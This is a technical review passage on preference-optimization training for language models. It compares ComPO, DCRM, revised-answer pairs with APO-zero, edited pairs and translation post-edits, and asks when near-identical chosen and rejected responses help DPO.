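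A mask can leave out shared text and keep a later difference, whereas step-level pairs cut off everything after a chosen point. But a mask could also select the wrong tokens, since a rare word might add a lot to the margin without being the reason one response is better. Masked tokens no longer contribute to the loss, but their probabilities can still change because training on the other tokens alters shared parameters.

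Of the methods here, sparse preference optimization comes closest to acting directly on shared wording, although its penalty encourages sparsity and does not involve comparing the two texts. When the responses are worded differently throughout, as two refusals can be, there may be little to mask.

### ComPO

Comparison-based preference optimization (ComPO) splits pairs by how far apart the two responses' log-probabilities are under the reference model. Chen and colleagues run ordinary direct alignment on pairs with a large enough gap. They argue that filtering out the remaining pairs would waste information, so they train on these too, but without the DPO loss or any other differentiable loss.

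For the remaining pairs, ComPO makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one helps. A change counts as favourable if it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Let $z_i$ be the $i$-th random change to the parameters, and let $y_i$ be −1 if it is favourable and +1 if it isn't. The basic version of the method then estimates a direction

$$\hat g=\underset{\lVert g\rVert_1\le\sqrt s,\;\lVert g\rVert\le1}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,\langle z_i,g\rangle$$

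and moves the parameters the opposite way. Here $m$ is the number of random changes, and $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. The constraint on this sum favours directions that concentrate on a few parameters, with a smaller $s$ allowing fewer.

A change that lowers both responses is therefore unfavourable, even if it widens the margin. For a single pair and very small changes, a random direction is favourable if it has a positive inner product with $g^+$ and a negative one with $g^-$. The share of directions that pass is the angle between the two gradients divided by 360 degrees:

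| Cosine | Angle | Favourable directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 5.1% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 2.3% |

The average of the favourable directions points along $g^+/\lVert g^+\rVert-g^-/\lVert g^-\rVert$, because the test depends only on the directions of the two gradients and treats them symmetrically. Normalized preference optimization would take the same step. So before the sparsity constraint takes effect, ComPO approximates normalized gradients by trial and error. This avoids computing gradients but requires many trials, and the number needed grows as the two responses become more similar.

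The number of parameters makes this harder. The output layer of Llama-3-8B alone has about half a billion, and a random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given gradient, so each comparison carries very little information. Chen and colleagues keep the problem manageable by changing only the output layer and discarding small entries of the estimated direction. Their proof that the basic method converges assumes that the true gradient is concentrated in relatively few parameters and that the comparisons agree with some underlying measure of alignment. Because of the second assumption, the proof cannot show that raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one is always an improvement.

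The method first appeared in 2025. The 2026 version adds an online variant that samples unlabelled responses from the current model, uses them to estimate how far the model has moved from the reference model, and adjusts the step size accordingly. The preferences still come from the original pairs.

Chen and colleagues report improvements over existing methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, including higher length-controlled win rates. Their measurements on individual pairs are consistent with less displacement. For Mistral and Llama, removing the pairs of nearly equal likelihood barely changed the win rate on its own, so any larger gains for those models would have to come from the comparison steps.

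The results are weaker evidence about similarity, because ComPO selects pairs by their likelihood gap, which can be wide even when the CHES score is very high. The comparison step doesn't depend on how the pairs are selected, so it could also be applied to the pairs with the highest CHES scores. That would test more directly whether pairs that DPO handles badly still contain something worth learning.

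## When near-identical pairs help

Razin and colleagues recommend curating preference pairs whose responses are clearly distinct. Another line of work recommends nearly the opposite, making the two responses as alike as possible except in the respect that matters.

### The argument for small differences

DPO learns from every difference between the two responses, including those unrelated to why one is better. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a story that ends with a particular sentence. If a model writes two stories independently, one may retell Little Red Riding Hood and the other Hansel and Gretel. When only one of them ends as requested, DPO on the pair teaches the model to prefer that fairy tale as well as the requested ending. If the chosen response is instead the same story with a corrected ending, the model learns little besides the ending.

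Training on more similar pairs worked better in two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, and the rejected response was a lowercase string of the wrong length. When the chosen responses were in capitals, the model quickly learned to write capitals but did not learn to count as well as when both responses were in lowercase. In the other task, the model had to write a story that started and ended with given sentences. Training on pairs with two different stories made the model less accurate than before training, while pairs with the same story made it more accurate.

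Ordinary data can have the same problem. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to prefer Gemma-2-9B's responses to those of the weaker Mistral-7B. The trained model wrote more emojis, which were more common in the chosen responses, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to prefer human solutions to its own on GSM8K, it wrote more digits, often in nonsensical calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

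### DCRM

Huang and Goyal turn the argument into a score, the distance calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM}(y^+,y^-)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

The reward margin $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's score from a separate reward model minus the rejected response's score. It is a proxy for the differences worth learning. The edit distance in tokens, $e_\Delta$, and the absolute gap in log-probability under the reference model, $p_\Delta$, are proxies for all the differences between the two responses.

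Suppose that a rejected biography gives a wrong date. One possible chosen response corrects the sentence and leaves the rest alone, and another is a new biography with the right date and a different layout. Both have a reward margin of 0.04, so the numerator is 0.01 in each case:

| Chosen response | Edit distance | Log-probability gap | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected copy | 19 | 5 | 0.01 / 25 = 0.0004 |
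| New biography | 400 | 99 | 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002 |

The corrected copy scores 20 times as high. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses would change only the sign of each score, so DCRM, like edit distance, cannot show whether the chosen response's probability will fall.

The study compares three kinds of dataset, all with prompts from UltraFeedback. In the first, both responses come from the same model, and a reward model picks the best and worst of five samples. In the second, the responses come from two different models, and the reward model decides which is better. The third uses the same responses as the second but always prefers the stronger model's. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.6% before DPO:

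| Training pairs | Edit distance | Log-probability gap | DCRM (×10⁻⁵) | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, the model itself | 427 | 32 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Same source, Mistral-7B | 526 | 159 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Two sources, reward model decides | 542 | 226 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Two sources, stronger model always preferred | 542 | 226 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

Across the trained models, average DCRM correlated with the improvement in this win rate at 0.59. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability gap, so combining them in DCRM helped only a little. On two other chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.49 and 0.20. The datasets also differ in who wrote the responses, and training on a model's own responses may help for reasons unrelated to distance.

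Selecting pairs by DCRM from a fixed pool of responses is a better test. For pairs from two sources, Huang and Goyal also selected by reward margin alone, which shows how much the distances add:

| Model | One response from each source | Largest reward margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 20.0% | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 22.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |

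For pairs from a single source, the ordinary method picks the largest reward margin. Selecting pairs by DCRM instead raised the win rate in all six comparisons, by 0.05 to 3.75 points. These runs all used plain DPO, so they are good evidence that closer pairs can be more useful when the reward margin stays reasonably large.

Two nearly identical responses usually have nearly identical quality, and similar pairs were of little use without a reward margin. When Huang and Goyal selected pairs from Llama-2's own responses, choosing the pair with the smallest edit distance gave a win rate of 14.0%, compared with 22.4% for the pair with the largest reward margin.

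Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, instead recommend pairs with large, consistent gaps in both reward and model probability, arguing that DPO converges faster on them. Their proof gives every response its own adjustable score, so it treats two responses as unrelated even when their wording is similar. The theorem also mistakenly restricts the sampling weight $\mu$ for large-gap pairs to values below 1. The recommendation needs a weight above 1, because a lower weight would make these pairs rarer than under uniform sampling and loosen the bound on convergence.

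### Revised answers and the choice of loss

Researchers can also create close pairs instead of selecting them. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called CLAIR. They used a response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the rejected response, asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve it with minimal changes, and used the revision as the chosen response.

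They built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo judged two responses from Llama. Another used existing judged responses from other models, mostly weaker than Llama. The last was a control for the reviser's strength, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch. The table gives the gain in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints:

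| Training pairs | Character edits | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised by GPT-4 Turbo | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Llama's own, judged | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Other models', judged | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo from scratch preferred | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

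The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo, but it depended on APO-zero, a loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in the same paper. With plain DPO, revised pairs did no better than judged pairs of Llama's own responses on either version. Of the five losses they tried, only APO-zero had a higher best score with revised pairs than with judged pairs. Averaged over all checkpoints, its advantage on revised pairs was 2.9 points on the June version and 2.2 on the August version.

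Let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The APO-zero loss is

$$-\sigma(r^+)+\sigma(r^-)$$

APO-zero weights each response's gradient by $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$. Both weights start at 0.25, so the first step has the same direction as a DPO step. If the chosen log-probability then falls by 10 and the rejected one by 30, with $\beta=0.1$, the weights become 0.197 and 0.045. The chosen response's weight is now more than four times the rejected one's, whereas DPO would still weight them equally. APO-zero therefore counteracts likelihood displacement in similar pairs once it begins.

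Another loss, APO-down, tends to lower the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one more. On the June version, training with it on the pairs from mostly weaker models gained 2.70 points, more than any other loss, while training on the revised pairs lost 1.05. Both results fit D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' explanation that raising the chosen response's probability helps only if that response is better than what the model already writes.

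They also tracked log-probabilities on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. The curves for the revised pairs and for those with answers written from scratch looked very similar, but the benchmark results differed greatly. The trend in chosen log-probability is evidently a poor guide to whether the model improves.

The revised pairs were also less alike than "minimal" suggests. Turning one response into the other took only 12% fewer character edits than in the judged pairs of Llama's own responses. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, and the kind of change GPT-4 Turbo made probably mattered more.

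### Closer pairs or better chosen responses?

A strong reviser makes the chosen response better as well as closer to the rejected one, so quality may explain the gains. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses, and that greater contrast between the two responses helps largely by raising that quality. But in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' control, a strong model also wrote the chosen responses, though from scratch, and the results were much worse. This suggests that quality isn't the full explanation.

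Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide another way to separate the two effects in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*. They had GPT-4 edit each rejected response into a new chosen one, using the original chosen response as a guide. In a variant, GPT-4 worsened the chosen response to make a new rejected one. They trained with both DPO and a weighted version of it, in which tokens that differ between the responses get two to four times the weight of shared tokens, depending on how unlikely they are under the model.

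The question-answering and mathematics columns give average accuracy for Llama-2-7B, and the last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B:

| Loss and pairs | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| DPO, edited chosen response | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Weighted, original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
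| Weighted, edited rejected response | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Weighted, edited chosen response | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

The third and fourth rows have the same chosen responses, so better chosen responses cannot explain the gains of 2.1 points in question answering and 1.2 on AlpacaEval 2. Mathematics scores did not improve. Editing the chosen response instead added another 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that its quality or wording matters too.

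The AlpacaEval gains also depend on the correction for length. Plain DPO on the edited pairs produced much shorter answers and a raw win rate of 14.4%, compared with 14.8% for the original pairs.

Jiang and colleagues then divided the 60,000 original pairs into six equal groups by normalized edit distance and ran DPO on each. The group with an average distance of 0.73 had the highest win rate, 10.5%, and the closest group, with an average of 0.57, had the lowest, 7.7%. Editing the chosen responses in the closest group reduced its average distance to 0.45 and raised its win rate to 10.8%. Closeness therefore seems to help when an editor has kept the useful difference, but not when the two responses just happen to be alike.

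Sharing text is not enough either. In another comparison, each rejected response kept the opening of the chosen one, and a model wrote the rest. The win rate was 15.2%, slightly below that of ordinary DPO. The shared opening cancels in the margin, so these pairs are much like ordinary pairs with shorter responses.

The *SPaR* method has a model refine its own failed responses until they satisfy the instruction. Cheng and colleagues found that leaving out the refined pairs lowered the share of prompts answered correctly by 2.6 points on IFEval, which automatically checks whether responses follow instructions such as word limits. String similarity was 0.90 for refined pairs and 0.85 for independently sampled ones, another modest difference.

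### Corrected translations

Translation agencies routinely produce close pairs when people correct machine translations. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) used each corrected translation as the chosen response and the machine's version as the rejected one. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, with IPO and measured both log-probabilities and translation quality.

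On English–German, both the correction and the machine translation became less probable, but the machine translation's probability fell more. Berger and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of the machine translation also lowers that of the correction. Quality still rose from 94.3 to 95.9 on XCOMET-XL, an automatic score out of 100, slightly above the 95.6 from SFT on the corrections. This is direct evidence that displacement on similar pairs can accompany better output.

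This was not enough for English–Russian translation, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. IPO raised its score only from 85.5 to 89.7, while SFT reached 95.3 and SFT followed by IPO with an SFT term reached 95.9. The model first had to learn to translate the text, and a loss that depends only on the margin does little to teach that.

In *StalePO* (September 2026), Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues deliberately lowered the probability of the chosen response. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on corrections of an older system's translations. The newer model's translations were already better than the corrections overall, but the corrections had better style. Plain DPO lowered the share of English–Hindi segments that passed all seven quality checks by 0.4 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

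StalePO builds on APO-down, a loss that at the first step gives the chosen gradient no weight and only lowers the rejected response's probability. Any early fall in the chosen response's probability therefore comes from the coupling between the two. StalePO adds a penalty if the model's original translation becomes less probable and a constraint on how far each token's distribution can move. It raised the pass rate by 14.9 points, or by 13.8 when professional translators checked the translations. APO-down alone gained 0.6 points, and adding only the penalty brought the gain to 7.4. On English–Turkish, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2.

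The penalty protects a good response outside the pair, which DPO does not do. But StalePO made Hindi translations less accurate, by 5.4 points on the automatic check and 3.5 on the human one.

### Can both kinds of advice be right?

The studies differ in what they count as similar, in their losses and in what they measure:

| Study | Similarity | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, percentile experiment | CHES score, edit distance, last hidden embeddings | DPO, IPO | Chosen log-probability |
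| Razin and colleagues, refusals | Length-normalized CHES score | DPO, IPO | Chosen log-probability and refusal rate |
| *DCRM* | Token edits and log-probability gap | DPO | Win rates |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Character edits, shared tokens | Five losses, including DPO | Benchmark scores, with log-probabilities on a sample |
| Jiang and colleagues | Normalized edit distance | DPO and a weighted version | Accuracy and win rates |
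| Berger and colleagues | Human corrections | IPO, with and without SFT | Log-probabilities and translation quality |

Much of the conflict between these results disappears once chosen log-probability and model quality are treated as separate outcomes. Training on a pair can lower the chosen log-probability and still improve the model, as it did with the German translations. But the fall can also be catastrophic, as it was in the refusal experiment, so neither outcome can be inferred from the other.

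The choice of loss explains less about when near-identical pairs help. The benefit of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revised pairs depended on APO-zero, but closer pairs improved results with plain DPO in *DCRM* and in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

Most of the helpful pairs were also far from identical. The closest dataset in *DCRM* had an average edit distance of 197 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues' closest edited group had a normalized distance of 0.45. In the GPT-2 experiment, where longer shared suffixes made the chosen response's probability fall further, the distance was as low as 0.17. The evidence is mixed for pairs that differ in only a few tokens. They helped on the artificial tasks in *SPaR*, but DPO on Fodeh and colleagues' near-identical records lowered the scores of four of six models.

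The two kinds of advice agree on some pairs. Two refusals that differ only in tone should have a small reward margin, and therefore a low DCRM. They also tend to have a high length-normalized CHES score, so filtering by either score would discard them. The advice is more likely to conflict on two worked solutions that differ only in one corrected number, because that pair has a high DCRM if the reward model gives the incorrect version a much lower reward. This follows from how the scores work, but confirming it would require comparing them on the same pairs.

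The way the pairs were made may also explain the conflicting results, though this is conjecture. In most of the helpful pairs, an editor improved the rejected response to produce the chosen one, whereas Fodeh and colleagues damaged a correct response to produce the rejected one. When the rejected response is the original, the shared suffix may gain probability instead of losing it, as in the earlier example of a corrected solution. The model also tends to assign a higher probability to its own rejected response than to the edited one, which should make the chosen gradient larger than the rejected gradient.

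Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues got better results by improving the rejected response than by worsening the chosen one, though they attribute the gap to GPT-4's difficulty in writing convincingly bad answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' curves fit only partly. Under DPO, rewards on the revised pairs started high but later fell towards the low values seen with APO-down, and rewards on the other datasets did the same. A clean test would improve and worsen the same responses with edits of equal size, and track the chosen log-probability in each case.
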